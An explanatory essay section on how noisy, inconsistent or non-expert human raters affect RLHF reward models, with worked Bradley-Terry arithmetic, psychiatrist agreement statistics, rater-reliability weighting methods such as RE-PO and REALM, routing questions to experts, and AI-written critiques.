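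Votes also cost money, and OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons. The reward model then has to learn from comparisons that include mistakes. Suppose 90% of careful, well-informed raters would prefer the tilt explanation, but 20% of all choices get flipped at random. The share of recorded choices for the tilt explanation is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between the two scores, and a 74% preference to a gap of 1.05. The right answer still scores higher at 74%, but by less than half as much. With β set to 1 in the usual RLHF objective, the larger gap would multiply the odds in favour of the tilt explanation by 9, and the smaller one by 2.8.

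Real mistakes tend to cluster on certain questions. Suppose raters flip 5% of choices on eight questions and 80% on two others that involve a common misconception. The average is still 20%. On the eight questions, the recorded preference for the right answer is 86% and the gap is 1.82. On the other two, the preference is 26% and the gap is −1.05, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. Collecting more judgements from the same raters would only make this result more certain.

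*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Gao and colleagues, which found that often 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. The same analysis found that 10 percentage points more noise can lower a model's win rate by tens of points. Well-informed raters can also disagree, so an inconsistent pair isn't necessarily the result of a rater's mistake.

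### Experts compared with crowdworkers

Researchers could measure the value of expertise by having experts and crowdworkers judge the same answers, training one model on each group's judgements, and comparing the two models. MultiPref, a dataset Miranda and colleagues published in 2024, has suitable data. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers compared each pair. They also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and said how clear their preference was.

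A limited search found no study that trained separate dialogue models on the two groups' judgements, though one may exist. *ResponseRank* uses MultiPref to study the strength of preferences, and Cao and colleagues use it to estimate how reliable each rater is.

How researchers test the models would matter as much as how they train them. MultiPref's official label for each pair is a majority vote that includes crowdworkers, so a model trained on crowdworkers' choices would get credit for agreeing with them. Questions with known solutions would be a fairer test. Researchers would also need to use the same number of judgements from each group. A graduate degree is only a rough measure of expertise, since it indicates knowledge of a subject but not care or skill in judging answers.

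The evidence is indirect. In a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers chose corrections less reliably as misconceptions became harder to recognise, so a rater's expertise probably matters most where a common belief is wrong. It may matter more if training makes wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree too. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After practising together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

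The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between replies. A value below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor agreement. The table shows results for five of the eight qualities.

| Quality | One psychiatrist's scores | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Being clear about the AI's limits | 0.087 | 0.223 |
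| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

These values look worse than the typical difference between scores, which was about half a point. The correlation is low partly because most replies scored fairly high, leaving little real variation to detect. But raters disagreed most where mistakes could do the most harm. The average deviation was 0.60 for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

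The low agreement about the AI's limits came largely from one psychiatrist, who gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In an interview, this psychiatrist said that a high score required the model to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that this colleague gave a 4.

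Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strict psychiatrist's scores reflect a consistent view that the replies were both more harmful and less helpful. This argument is uncertain because the paper describes 5 as the best score for every quality, but then treats this psychiatrist's high scores for harm as a sign of greater danger. If 5 meant the least harm, the psychiatrist considered the replies the safest.

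Experts' judgements can also be hard for a model to reproduce. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B give the same scores as nine experts who had rated business proposals based on patents. They used prompts, fine-tuning and direct edits to the model's parameters. Even with the method that worked best for each expert, the model matched the expert's exact score only 23% to 46% of the time. This result doesn't show how often the experts agreed with one another, and the model learned from only a few examples from each expert.

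The researchers also gave the editing method each expert's own description of their criteria. This improved accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another, and reduced it for the other seven. The experts had written their descriptions after scoring the proposals, so they may have been explaining their decisions in hindsight. If experts can't fully describe how they judge, a rubric they write may not capture their judgement either.

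### Mistakes or different standards?

Developers need to know whether raters disagree because some of them are wrong or because they want different things. A rater with a different standard should give the same answer a similar score twice and be able to explain why, whereas a careless mistake is less likely to recur. The strict psychiatrist's low scores followed a rule that the psychiatrist could state, but the data don't show how much each psychiatrist's scores would vary from one day to the next.

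In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Each student rated the answers one by one, from 1 to 5, and compared them in pairs at another time. Bansal and colleagues had used different people for ratings and comparisons.

| | Same preference or both a tie | Opposite preferences |
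|---|---|---|
| One student, two formats | 60% | 12% |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% |

Students matched their own judgements only slightly more often than they matched another student's, which suggests that stable personal standards did not cause most of the disagreement. However, they contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other, so personal standards probably played some part. The pairs themselves were rarely the cause, since only about a quarter of those that produced strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

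Ghafouri and colleagues found more obvious inconsistency in two safety and preference datasets, whose raters they don't describe as experts. One person saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm, but scored a reworded version 0. In 16.7% of pairs of requests that meant the same thing, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Raters' demographic backgrounds and political views did little to predict inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

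Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also raised the average harm rating, because consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement too permissive. The scale itself could explain part of this pattern. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict raters as well as reliable ones. The researchers did not test whether removing inconsistent raters leads to a better reward model.

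Both explanations therefore have some support. The students' and crowdworkers' judgements contain a lot of error, while the psychiatrists disagreed at least partly about what a good reply should do. Developers can check who is right about a question of fact, such as the cause of the seasons, but not about how often a chatbot should remind a distressed user that it is an AI.

If developers treat differences in raters' standards as errors, their corrections may not work. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks, with up to 100 simulated raters. Filtering out individual wrong labels helped little when the raters actually had different preferences. Using separate parts of the reward model for different preferences worked much better. If two of the psychiatrists gave a reply scores of 4 and 2, averaging would give it a 3, which neither of them would have chosen.

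### Giving reliable raters more weight

When disagreement does come from mistakes, developers can try to identify the raters who make them, and many do this by screening. *RLHF Deciphered* lists two usual criteria, agreement with other raters and agreement with experts. Only the second would keep a rater who is right when most of the others share a misconception.

Developers can also keep all the raters but give some of them more influence. The method that Cao and colleagues propose estimates each rater's reliability while training the dialogue model. For each comparison, it calculates the probability that the rater chose correctly:

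w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Here η is the rater's estimated reliability, and p is the probability that the chosen answer is better according to the current dialogue model. Suppose p is 0.3, meaning the model gives the other answer a higher chance of being better. If the rater's estimated reliability is 0.9, w is 0.79, and training raises p towards that value. If it is 0.6, w is only 0.39, and training raises p much less. The method then moves each rater's estimated reliability towards the average w of their choices. This requires a record of who made each choice, but no answer key.

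On MultiPref, which has 227 raters, adding this method to direct preference optimisation raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. AlpacaEval's judge is a language model, so the higher scores may not mean that the answers were more accurate. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels in another dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones.

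The method can also underestimate good raters, because it relies on the model's own estimate of which answer is better. Suppose the model gives the distance explanation an 80% chance of being better, and two raters both start with a reliability of 0.9. The rater who chooses distance gets a w of 0.97, and the one who correctly chooses tilt gets 0.69. After enough questions like this, the method would assign the mistaken rater a higher reliability than the expert. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause this problem.

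Questions with known answers can provide an independent check on raters. In 2019, Scale AI tracked each rater's performance by mixing into their work items that OpenAI's researchers had already judged. This check measures expertise only if the questions cover the subjects the raters will judge and the prepared answers are correct.

Reliability can also vary by subject. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each rater a separate reliability for each task, so a doctor could count for more on medicine than on tax law. They assume that a rater of reliability β gives the model's answer with probability β and guesses otherwise. With K possible answers, the probability that the rater gives a particular label is

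βP + (1 − β) / K

where P is the model's own probability for that label. If β is low, the formula expects mostly guesses, so the model barely changes when it sees one of that rater's labels.

The researchers tested this on sorting comments and reviews into categories, such as toxic or not, using labels from real crowdworkers. On the three datasets where crowdworkers differed widely in quality, their method beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. However, the researchers had selected the best and worst crowdworkers from each dataset, which makes differences in reliability easier to find. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to open conversation.

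### Sending questions to experts

Experts are expensive, so developers may want to use them only where crowdworkers are likely to be wrong. Suppose one question in five is specialised, and crowdworkers judge 80% of ordinary questions correctly but only 45% of specialised ones. Suppose also that experts judge 90% of both kinds correctly but cost five times as much.

| Who judges | Correct judgements | Average cost per question |
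|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 73% | 1 |
| Majority of three crowdworkers | 80% | 3 |
| Experts for specialised questions, one crowdworker for the rest | 82% | 1.8 |
| Experts for everything | 90% | 5 |

In this invented example, sending the specialised questions to experts gives better results than voting and costs less. But developers have to identify those questions first, and if they find only half of them, accuracy drops to about 78%. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to skip questions beyond their expertise, which works only if raters can recognise those questions. The seasons question looks easy, so few people would skip it. Sending only disputed answers to experts would also miss this question if the crowdworkers all agreed on the wrong explanation.

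According to *The Expertise Problem*, a rater may be an expert on only some parts of a task. If a question asks whether a medicine is tax-deductible, one sentence of the answer might need a pharmacist to judge it and the next an accountant. The paper found that a leading RLHF algorithm ignored such differences because it assumed that all feedback was equally reliable.

### Critiques that help raters

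Developers can give raters more information instead of finding better-informed ones. Sparrow's raters saw extracts from web pages, and a language model can also point out possible errors. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, critiqued computer code. It found many real bugs but also reported some that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

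A critique changes the rater's task from finding a fault to checking one. Like Sparrow's extracts, it can alert raters to a fact they wouldn't have thought to look up, such as when Earth is closest to the Sun. Critiques help less when checking them takes as much knowledge as judging the answer, as it might with a medical diagnosis. A rater who can't check a false critique may reject a correct answer because of it. Even if critiques help raters find more errors, researchers still need to train a dialogue model on the feedback to see whether the model improves.

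### Which kinds of feedback need expertise most

No study discussed here varied both the kind of feedback and the rater's knowledge, so we can only infer how much expertise each kind needs from what raters have to do. Judging by those tasks, corrections need the most subject knowledge, followed by critiques and hints.

Verdicts and comparisons require less knowledge than corrections when the fault is obvious, but they also make a rater's ignorance harder to detect. Someone who knows nothing about tax law may be unable to write a correction, and the developer will notice that it's missing. The same person can still choose between two answers about tax law, and the developer can't tell that choice from an accountant's. Asking raters for a short reason with each comparison would reveal some of these guesses, but it would take longer.

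When an expert writes a rubric, both their knowledge and their errors can affect every answer scored with it. The expert might leave out a common mistake or include a false criterion, so it makes sense to have a second expert check the rubric before training starts.
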